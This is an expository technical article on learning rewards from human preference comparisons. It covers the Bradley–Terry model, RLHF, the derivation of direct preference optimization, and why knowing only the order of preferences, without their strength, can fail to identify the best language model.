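# Using partial information about preference strength to learn rewards and fine-tune language models

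## From human comparisons to a reward

In reward learning, developers infer a numerical score from human judgements and then train a system to score highly on it. Developers of chat assistants rely on this method, and most of the judgements they use are comparisons, in which an annotator reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Suppose an annotator compares two pairs of answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. She picks the better answer each time, and the dataset records both choices identically, as one win each. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use these two cases to argue that developers collect the wrong kind of data. They prove that knowing which answers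 people prefer, but not how strongly, can leave a developer unable to identify the best model.

The two entries don't record preference strength, which is how much better a person considers one option than another. An annotator could supply some of this information without scoring every answer numerically, for instance by writing "slightly better" or "much better". Whether these labels are worth collecting depends on what the standard methods already learn from only which answer was preferred.

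### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. A language model is a policy because it gives a probability to each possible response (the action) to a prompt (the situation). A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, response or action, and reinforcement learning (RL) methods adjust a policy until its average reward is high. In a task with many steps, such as controlling a walking robot, the sequence of situations and actions is called a trajectory, and its reward is the sum of the rewards along the way.

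RL needs a reward function, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a robot that maximises a simple formula often won't do what anyone wanted.

One way to avoid this problem is to watch somebody who already does the task well. In *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Arora and Doshi (2018) define inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour), so every IRL algorithm needs a principle for choosing among them. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, proposed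 choosing a reward function under which the expert's total reward exceeds that of any other policy by a margin, according to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

Demonstrations don't help when people cannot perform the task. Few people could steer a robot with many joints and a non-human body, but most can tell which of two attempts is closer to what they had in mind. Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train a policy in a simulated world. A person watches pairs of clips of the policy's behavior, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair. A neural network learns a reward function from these choices, and an RL algorithm trains the policy on the learned reward while the person continues to compare new clips. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot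 to do backflips and land upright.

Writers disagree about whether learning a reward from human comparisons counts as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) treats the two as sharing a goal, which is to learn a hidden human reward, but using preferences as evidence instead of a human policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says it is not an inverse problem in the IRL sense, because the analyst isn't trying to rationalise observed behaviour, but learns a reward from judgements and then solves an ordinary RL problem. Strictly, IRL uses demonstrations, but the term is also commonly used in a looser sense that includes human comparisons of behaviour.

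### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to numbers, one needs an assumption about how a person's picks depend on the reward. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of a response. The probability that the person prefers $y_1$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

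Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ turns the first form into the second, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is 0, the person is equally likely to pick either response. If it is 1, they pick the better response 73% of the time, and if it is 3, 95% of the time. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with a gap in points corresponding to a chance of winning.

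Fitting a reward then becomes a standard statistical exercise: choose the reward function that makes the recorded picks most probable. If $y_w$ is the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser, the loss for that comparison is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

and training minimises its average over the dataset. When the two rewards are equal the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 when the winner leads by 3 and climbs to 3.05 when the winner trails by 3. For robots, Christiano and colleagues put the summed reward of each clip in place of $r(x,y)$. They also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people make slips at some constant rate however obvious the choice.

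The reward difference in this model represents preference strength. In principle, a developer could estimate this difference by showing the same pair of answers to many people, or to one person many times, and counting how often each answer wins. Whitfill and Slocum raise two objections. First, real datasets typically hold only one comparison per pair, which is too few to estimate how often each answer wins. Second, even unlimited repetition would measure how reliably people prefer one answer to the other rather than how much they care. Nearly everyone would pick the correctly spelled answer, and nearly everyone would pick the safe medical advice, so both pairs would get about the same large reward difference.

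For a single recorded win, widening the reward gap between winner and loser always lowers the loss. The final size of the gap therefore depends on the other comparisons in the dataset and on how the network generalises between pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives this dependence on generalisation as its reason for seeking a separate signal of preference strength.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

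Applied to language models, the whole procedure has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, divides it into three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, usually by having it imitate good example answers.
2. They collect human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. The reward model is typically a language model with one small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response, and the Bradley–Terry loss above is what trains it.
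3. They optimise the language model with RL. The model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

The third step needs a brake. A reward model is only accurate on text like the text its annotators saw, and a policy that wanders far from there can collect high scores for poor answers. So developers subtract a penalty for departing from the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The objective is

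$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of responses from the policy $\pi$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under $\pi$ of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

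RLHF is now only one part of the training that developers do after the initial training on text. Lambert describes it as the dominant method in preference fine-tuning, the stage between instruction tuning and a newer kind of RL that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Preference fine-tuning covers the qualities that programs can't check.

### A constant that makes no difference

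Suppose a developer adds 100 to the reward of every response to one particular prompt. If two responses had rewards of 3 and 1, they now have 103 and 101. The difference is still 2, so the Bradley–Terry probability is the same as before, and no quantity of comparisons between responses to that prompt could reveal the change. In symbols, for any function $f$ of the prompt alone,

$$\big(r(x,y_1) + f(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y_2) + f(x)\big) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

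The best policy also stays the same. The reward goes up by 100 whatever the policy answers to that prompt, so every policy gains equally and their ranking doesn't change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proves both facts and treats two reward functions as equivalent when they differ only by such an $f(x)$.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change the implied choices, but doubling every reward doubles the differences and so makes the implied choices more certain. Because the constant can be different for every prompt, a developer can't use a score of 7 on a cookery question and 3 on a tax question to judge which answer is better. Only the differences between rewards within a prompt are meaningful. Their relative sizes across prompts also matter, because they affect which improvements training favors when it can't make them all.

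### Training the policy without a reward model

The RL step takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, because it involves several large models and needs fresh samples from the policy throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips this step and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Its derivation starts from the objective above.

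Put both terms of the objective under one average, so that the task is to maximise the average of $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into minimising the average of

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y) \;=\; \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right would be a policy itself if its values summed to one over all responses. They don't, but dividing by their sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. Call the result $\pi^*$. The quantity to minimise is now the divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two policies are identical, the optimum is

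$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$. If a prompt has only two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the reference policy produces them equally often, the optimal policy produces the better one 73% of the time when $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time when $\beta = 0.5$, because a smaller $\beta$ penalizes departures from the reference policy less.

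Nobody can use this formula directly on a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward of a response is now a matter of how much more probable the response has become, plus a term that is awkward to compute but is the same for every response to the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences of rewards within a prompt, so the awkward term cancels. It is a constant of exactly the harmless kind described above. Write $\hat r_\theta$ for the term that remains, with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$:

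$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Putting this into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big),$$

again averaged over the dataset. It depends only on probabilities that the two language models can compute for responses already in the dataset. Training needs no separate reward model and no new samples.

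The quantity $\hat r_\theta$, which is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, is the implicit reward. In the two-response example with $\beta = 1$, the implicit rewards are $\log(0.73/0.5)$ and $\log(0.27/0.5)$, and their difference is 1, the true difference. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, as long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, each family of equivalent rewards has exactly one member of this form, so the rewriting loses no generality. The equivalence with RLHF holds only for ideal optima, and it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is right and that the network can represent the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues also found, in experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters, that DPO did at least as well as the RL version at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue.

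During training, DPO gives a pair more weight when the implicit reward puts its two responses in the wrong order, and less as the policy learns the right order. The weight depends only on the policy's own current estimate, so if the policy is equally wrong about the spelling pair and the medical pair, the two corrections get equal weight. The same is true of a reward model trained on the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, because its weights also depend only on its own current estimate.

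### From order to full scores

Annotators could tell a developer more than the order of two answers, and there are several stages between the order and a complete set of numbers. With invented figures, the annotator's two pairs look like this at each stage:

| Feedback | What the annotator supplies | The spelling pair and the medical pair |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Which answer is better | The correctly spelled answer wins; the accurate answer wins |
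| Order of differences | Which of two improvements is larger | Correcting the advice is a larger improvement than correcting the spelling |
| Graded labels | A category of strength for each pair | "Slightly better"; "significantly better" |
| Numerical differences | A number for each improvement | Worth $1; worth $50 |
| Full scores | A number for every answer, on one scale | 80 against 81; 10 against 60 |

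Ordinal feedback shows which option a person prefers, but not by how much. Cardinal feedback also shows the relative sizes of the differences between options, so one improvement can be worth twice another. Partial cardinal feedback gives some information about these relative sizes, but less than a full numerical reward would. It includes rankings of the differences by size, graded labels, and numerical differences for some of the pairs.

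The stages are not strictly ordered. If an annotator marks the preferred answer in each of two pairs "significantly better", the labels don't show which improvement is larger, but a direct comparison of the two improvements would. A rating scale is also not cardinal just because it uses numbers. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, an answer rated 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1, whereas five dollars are worth five times as much as one dollar. Terminology also varies. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls graded labels "ordinal feedback" because the grades have an order but no fixed spacing. This is statistically correct, but the term then covers both data that include preference strength and data that omit it.

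Full scores add little to numerical differences. They add only the level of the answers, which is constant for a given prompt and so doesn't change the best policy, though it may still affect training when data is limited. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observe that when only the winner is known, both answers could be good, both could be poor, or there could be one of each. A developer would want to imitate both answers in the first case and neither in the second. The rating gap, which is the difference between the two answers' numerical ratings, can reveal that one answer is good and the other poor, but distinguishing two good answers from two poor ones requires the ratings themselves.

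### Why the field settled on binary choices

Annotators often record how strong their preferences are, but developers then discard that information. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, on preference data, gives the example of an eight-point scale that the AI company Anthropic used for early versions of its assistant Claude, running from one answer being far better to the other being far better. Lambert notes that almost everyone reduces such labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, because the Bradley–Terry loss takes labels in that form.

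Researchers came to prefer comparisons over numbers because they believed people could give them more consistently. Christiano and colleagues wrote that people found consistent comparisons much easier to give than consistent absolute scores, but this was their experience of running the experiments, and they reported no measurement of it. They did test whether comparisons or scores made better training data, but the labels came from a program that knew the true reward exactly. On simulated robots, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale that a network had trouble predicting them. On Atari video games, neither format was consistently better. Since the program made no errors, the robot result is evidence about how easily a network fits scores, not about how noisy human scores are. Later authors repeated the claim about people, often as common knowledge.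 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states flatly that a person cannot give a paragraph of text a meaningful score but can reliably say which of two is better. Viano and colleagues, who go on to use ratings, also describe comparisons as easier to collect and less noisy. Whitfill and Slocum write that earlier researchers avoided numbers because of worries about noise, calibration between annotators, and mental effort. Lambert, however, calls the bare pairwise comparison "a convention, not a law". The objections to numbers may well hold for absolute scores, but they are a weaker argument against asking an annotator who has just compared two answers whether the better one is better by a little or a lot.

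## When knowing the order of responses is not enough

Some projects don't need preference strength. Suppose a company has a fixed list of fifty customer questions and wants one approved answer to each. It can choose each answer separately, so it only needs to know which candidate is best for each question. A policy's average reward is a sum with one term per prompt, and choosing the best response to every prompt makes each term as large as possible. The company's choices would be the same even if one question mattered a thousand times more than the rest.

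Preference strength matters when a policy can improve in some cases only by getting worse in others. Language model developers face such trade-offs for several reasons.

### Where the trade-offs come from

A language model answers every prompt with the same limited set of weights, so a training step that improves one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum looked for this effect by tracking the loss on 100 validation prompts during a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. DPO training normally starts from the reference policy, where every implicit reward is zero, so a higher loss means that training has raised the odds of the rejected response relative to the chosen one. Trade-offs between prompts would produce this pattern, but so would poor generalisation to prompts outside the training set or incorrect validation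 labels. The 27% comes from a single run and doesn't show that the higher losses were unavoidable.

The penalty for moving away from the reference policy creates a trade-off even for a network of unlimited capacity. The size of a reward difference determines how far the optimal policy moves from the reference policy. Take two prompts with two responses each, which the reference policy produces equally often, and let $\beta = 1$. If the better response's reward is higher by 0.2 on one prompt and by 3 on the other, the optimal policy gives the better response 55% of the time on the first prompt and 95% on the second. The divergence from the reference policy is about a hundred times as large on the second prompt as on the first. A developer who knows only the order of the responses can't tell which prompt should get the larger shift. The problem shrinks as $\beta$ approaches zero, because the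 optimal policy then gives the best response almost every time, regardless of how much higher its reward is.

Knowing the order of outcomes is also not enough when outcomes are uncertain. A robot might have to choose between a slow, safe route and a shortcut on which it falls half the time. Its owner likes a quick arrival best, then a slow arrival, then a fall. If these outcomes have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the shortcut averages 0.5 and the safe route is better. If the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, the shortcut is better, although the order hasn't changed. Language models sample their responses at random, so the same problem arises when comparing a policy that is always mediocre with one that is usually excellent but sometimes badly wrong.

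### Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove a theorem about the trade-off between prompts. They assume that a developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, which imply that she ranks models by their average reward under some reward function. An algorithm must choose from a set of feasible models using a list of comparisons, each showing which of two responses to a prompt she prefers. They show that no algorithm can choose her most preferred feasible model for every possible preference and every feasible set, however many comparisons it receives.

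The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

1. Let the feasible models be $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$, which behave identically except on prompts $x_1$ and $x_2$. The first model is better on $x_1$ and the second is better on $x_2$.
2. Imagine two developers who agree about which response is better on every prompt. One cares more about $x_1$ and so prefers $\pi^{(1)}$ overall, while the other cares more about $x_2$ and prefers $\pi^{(2)}$.
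3. Every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, so both developers produce exactly the same dataset.
4. Given the same dataset, the algorithm returns the same model to both. One of them gets the model she likes less.

Whitfill and Slocum illustrate this with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one of them, a gain worth 100. Model B has better spelling and style on the other two, gains worth 0.2 each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but its total gain is 0.4, while model A's is 100. If the medical prompt were instead a trivial question on which model A's gain was worth 0.3, model B would be the right choice, but the comparison results would be the same.

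The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that ordinal methods usually fail. When Whitfill and Slocum asked human annotators to choose between pairs of models that differed on three prompts, ordinary DPO favoured the annotator's choice in 83% of 401 cases. The theorem also covers only comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Annotators could instead compare whole models, which would answer the developer's question without any measure of preference strength, but Whitfill and Slocum think one such comparison might take weeks.

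### Reading strength from how often people agree

A defender of ordinary RLHF has a good reply to the theorem. The developer in the proof never makes a mistake, whereas real annotators are inconsistent, and under the Bradley–Terry model their inconsistency carries information about strength. If people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, turning the model's formula around gives

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

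Suppose the better response wins 95% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another. The reward differences are about 2.9 and 0.4, so the first improvement is about seven times as large as the second. The two developers in the proof would then produce different data, because each would choose more consistently on the prompt she cared about. With unlimited repetition, binary choices would identify every reward difference, and the impossibility result would no longer hold.

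This reply is mathematically correct, but it requires many annotators to compare the same responses. If 19 out of 20 annotators choose the same response, the estimated lead is 2.9. With one more dissenter it would be 2.2, and with none it would be infinite. The method works worst for the clearest preferences, because annotators rarely disagree about them.

Real datasets have much less data per prompt than this. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, counted the comparisons in two collections of human preferences released by Nvidia. After removing ties, they found only one pair of responses for 6,764 of the 6,765 training prompts in HelpSteer2 and 22,112 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. A developer could make up for the lack of repeated judgments by chaining together overlapping pairs for the same prompt, but these datasets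 rarely have more than one pair per prompt. Most pairs in HelpSteer3 have judgments from at least three annotators, but three votes can only split 3–0 or 2–1, which the formula turns into leads of infinity and 0.7.

### Noise that varies between prompts

More repetition wouldn't answer the other objection, that people may agree because a choice is obvious and not because it is important. Khorasani and colleagues use a model that makes this objection precise. An annotator perceives the value of response $y_i$ as

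$$U_i = r(x,y_i) + q(x)\,\varepsilon_i,$$

and picks the response with the higher perceived value. The errors $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution, and $q(x)$ sets how large the errors are on prompt $x$. The difference between two such errors follows the logistic distribution, so

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

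The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which $q(x) = 1$ for every prompt. In the general case, binary choices determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise, because multiplying the rewards and the noise on a prompt by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged. People choose the better response 95% of the time when the reward gap is 0.3 and the noise level is 0.1, and also when the gap is 30 and the noise level is 10. The small gap could come from a spelling mistake that everyone spots, and the large one from medical advice that annotators find hard to judge.

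Another result of Whitfill and Slocum shows how much this matters. They prove that two reward functions rank all models in the same way exactly when

$$r^{(1)}(x,y) = a\,r^{(2)}(x,y) + b(x),$$

where $a$ is a positive number that must be the same for every prompt. Under the noise model, unlimited binary choices leave the developer with a separate unknown factor $a(x)$ for each prompt. Relative strengths within a prompt survive: if the choices imply that the best response leads the second by twice as much as the second leads the third, this holds at any noise level. A noise level that is unknown but constant across prompts is also fairly harmless, since it rescales all the rewards together and the developer can adjust $\beta$ to compensate. But if noise varies from prompt to prompt, she can no longer tell whether an improvement on one prompt is worth more than an improvement on another, and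 the theorem's two developers need to know exactly that.

Strength labels may not remove this ambiguity either. Annotators for HelpSteer3 graded the strength of each preference from 1 to 3, and Khorasani and colleagues tested whether stronger grades predict agreement. They set aside one annotator's judgment at a time, kept the cases in which the remaining annotators all favoured the same response, and checked whether the missing annotator favoured it too. When the others' average grade was 1.5 or lower, the missing annotator agreed 96.35% of the time. When it was higher, the missing annotator agreed 100% of the time, in almost 4,000 judgments. Stronger grades therefore do predict agreement, but an annotator might give a 3 because one response is much better or because she is sure that it is better. Khorasani and colleagues point out that their test can't distinguish a large reward gap from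 one that is large only relative to the noise.

### When annotators want different things

So far, disagreement has been a kind of error around a shared reward. People also disagree because they have different tastes, and a low level of agreement can then hide strong preferences. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse what a forced choice between two responses can reveal when nobody records who made it. They prove that the choices determine the overall balance of opinion and nothing about its causes. A 50–50 split, for example, fits all of these situations:

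| Behind the 50–50 split | Two annotators disagree | One annotator, asked twice, changes her answer | Annotators decline to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two equal camps hold firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires one | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of zero in every row. To tell the rows apart, a developer has to ask some annotators the same question twice and let others decline to choose, but doesn't have to ask anyone how strong their preference is. Saravanan and colleagues checked these results only on synthetic data generated from their own model.

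When camps differ in how much they care, treating their disagreement as noise can change the policy. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of users and three lengths of summary:

| Summary | Group A | Group B | Group C | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
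| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons with short summaries, because groups A and C each choose medium 73% of the time while group B nearly always chooses short. By symmetry, medium beats long by the same margin. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. DPO therefore makes medium summaries the most probable in this example. The Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer samples. In another of their examples, raising one response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two. Shirali and colleagues also prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous binary comparisons, even with unlimited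 data.

### What a choice among three responses adds

Before asking about preference strength, a developer might try collecting more informative orderings. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that this works for one part of the problem. In the paper's model, an annotator's reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, such as relevance and style, and the weights differ between people. The aim is to learn how the weights are distributed across the population when each person makes only one choice.

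Binary choices aren't enough to learn how preferences differ across a population. Suppose half the population has weights $w$ and the other half has weights $-w$. Whichever two responses the developer shows, the two halves cancel and each response wins exactly 50% of the time. This holds for every $w$, so a population with strong opposing views produces the same data as one with no views.

Adding a third response can let the developer learn how strongly annotators feel, even if they only pick their favourite. Suppose the responses are short, medium and long, with lengths coded as $-1$, 0 and 1, and half the annotators give length a weight of $t$ while the other half give it a weight of $-t$. Under the usual extension of the Bradley–Terry model to three options, annotators choose the medium response a fraction $1/(1 + e^{t} + e^{-t})$ of the time. If nobody cares about length, $t$ is 0 and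 the fraction is 33%. If $t$ is 3, the fraction is only 5%, because one half usually chooses the long response and the other half the short one.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from econometrics, where Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved it in 2012. One choice per person from at least three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, provided there are unlimited people, the features vary enough, the distribution doesn't have extremely heavy tails, and the responses a person sees are unrelated to her tastes. Many varied binary choices from each person would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

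The evidence from training is modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user made one choice between phrases. They then trained a separate policy for each group of users their algorithm found. With three-way choices, the best policy for each of the opposite personalities ranked phrases correctly 58% of the time, compared with 52% and 55% with binary choices. For the remaining personality, accuracy fell from 65% to 63%. Policies trained on more data, with the users' true personalities known, reached 71% to 77%.

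Three-way choices don't help with noise that varies between prompts. The noise level divides every reward on a prompt by the same number, however many responses the annotator sees, so large gaps with large noise still look like small gaps with small noise. The impossibility theorem also still holds with three-way choices, because two developers who agree on the order within every prompt would give identical rankings of any number of responses.

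### Best-of-N data

Developers often build comparisons by sampling $N$ responses from a model, picking the best, and pairing it with one of the others. It would be natural to expect a reward model trained on such data to learn how much better the best response is. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what it learns instead. Their cleanest case draws the rejected response independently of the other $N$. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss then leads to the reward

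$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \frac{P_{\text{best of }N}(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $P_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of sampling the response, $P_{\text{best of }N}$ is the probability that it comes out as the best of $N$, and $c(x)$ is a constant for each prompt. This reward puts responses in the right order, but the sizes of its gaps have little to do with quality. Write $F(y)$ for the share of sampled responses that are no better than $y$. When any single response is improbable, the gap between $y$ and $y'$ is close to

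$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

The true rewards affect this formula only through their order. If one response is better than 90% of samples and another is better than 45%, the learned gap is about 2.1 when $N$ is 4 and about 10.4 when $N$ is 16. These gaps would be the same whether the better response corrected a spelling error or a medical one. The gap also widens if the sampling model produces more responses that fall between the two in quality, since $F(y)$ and $F(y')$ then move further apart.

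In the versions that developers use, the rejected response comes from the same $N$ samples as the chosen one. The better response is then always preferred, so the learned rewards have no finite solution unless they are bounded. Pukdee and colleagues prove that with bounded rewards, the result approaches the independent case as $N$ increases. The gaps between rewards in such a model therefore mostly reflect the developer's sampling procedure rather than preference strength.

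### A test for whether strength could matter

A developer can check whether strength could change her choice of policy before she pays anyone to label it:

1. Take two policies that training might plausibly produce, and have annotators rank samples of their responses to a range of prompts.
2. For each prompt, go down the ranking and check whether one policy is always at least as likely as the other to give a response of that quality or better. If the same policy passes on every prompt and stays at least as close to the reference policy, it is the better choice under any reward function with that order, and strength makes no difference.
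3. If each policy is ahead somewhere, assign the largest and smallest believable values to the improvements. Strength matters if the better policy changes.
4. If it does change, check whether the existing comparisons already settle the question. They can do so if many people have judged each pair, their tastes are similar, and they find the prompts about equally hard to judge. Otherwise the developer needs information about strength that her comparisons don't contain.

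## What comparisons of differences add to an ordering

An annotator who has compared two pairs of answers can also say which of the two improvements is larger, without putting a number on either. If there are enough options to compare, these judgements determine a complete numerical scale. With fewer options, they leave a range of possible scales, and a developer has to check whether the same policy is best under every scale in the range.

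### From ranked differences to numbers

Suppose someone owns a toaster and a floor waxer, and may swap the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender, but not both. If she swaps the toaster, moving from toaster to waffle iron is worth at least as much to her as moving from waxer to blender. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proposed this experiment as a way to compare differences in utility, the economist's word for reward, from people's choices. It works only if the appliances neither complement nor replace one another. Many economists have accepted only utilities that represent an order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) describe the major departure from that doctrine as Suppes's view that utility represents differences in preference, with choices still providing the evidence for it.

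Suppes and Winet start from a person's ranking of options and her ranking of the differences between them. They put eleven axioms on the two rankings, which come to this in plain words:

- She can compare any two options and any two differences, and both rankings are transitive (four axioms).
- A difference has the same size in either direction, and options she finds equally good are interchangeable (two axioms).
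- If $y$ lies between $x$ and $z$, the step from $x$ to $y$ is smaller than the step from $x$ to $z$. Adjoining steps also add up: if each of two adjoining steps is no larger than its counterpart in another such pair, the same is true of their totals (two axioms).
- Any two options have a midpoint, an option equally far from both.
- If one difference is smaller than another, some option inside the larger interval marks off a step at least as big as the smaller difference.
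- No difference is infinitely larger than another. A finite number of equal steps, each no bigger than the smaller difference, will cross the larger one.

Suppes and Winet prove that some utility function $u$ then matches both rankings, and that any other function that matches them has the form $\alpha u + \beta$, with $\alpha$ positive. The second result follows mainly from the midpoints. If two options have utilities 0 and 1, their midpoint must have utility 1/2, and the next two midpoints must have utilities 1/4 and 3/4. After ten rounds, neighbouring utilities are less than a thousandth apart, and the gaps keep shrinking with further rounds. Every option between the first two falls between neighbouring midpoints, so two functions that match both rankings and agree on the first two options must also agree on every option between them.

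The reward's scale and origin remain arbitrary, but this does little harm because changing them doesn't change how a developer would rank models by average reward. She would still have to tune $\beta$.

The difficulty is that the midpoint axiom requires infinitely many options, unless the person is indifferent between all of them. Each midpoint creates two new intervals, which must have midpoints of their own. Suppes and Winet acknowledge that six appliances can't satisfy their axioms, but expect a longer list to come closer.

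### Preference systems

Annotators work with finite lists and can't always decide. Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Concepts for Decision Making under Severe Uncertainty*, therefore allow both rankings to have gaps. Their preference system consists of a set of options and two relations:

- $R_1$ contains the pair $(a,b)$ if $a$ is at least as good as $b$.
- $R_2$ contains $\big((a,b),(c,d)\big)$ if moving from $b$ to $a$ is at least as large an improvement as moving from $d$ to $c$.

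Each relation must be transitive, but either may leave some items unranked. A gap can mean that the analyst hasn't seen enough of the person's choices, or that the person has no settled view, perhaps because she doesn't know one of the options well.

A preference system is consistent if at least one function $u$, with values between 0 and 1, agrees with everything in it:

$$(a,b)\in R_1 \;\Rightarrow\; u(a)\ge u(b),$$

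$$\big((a,b),(c,d)\big)\in R_2 \;\Rightarrow\; u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d),$$

with equality exactly when the person judges the two sides equal. Usually many functions qualify. To avoid counting the same function on several scales, Jansen and colleagues keep only those that run from 0 for the lowest value to 1 for the highest. They also introduce a threshold $\delta$. Wherever the person states a strict preference, the two utilities must differ by at least $\delta$, and wherever she ranks one improvement strictly above another, the two differences must also differ by at least $\delta$. One can read $\delta$ as the smallest difference she can notice, or as the smallest she wants to influence the decision.

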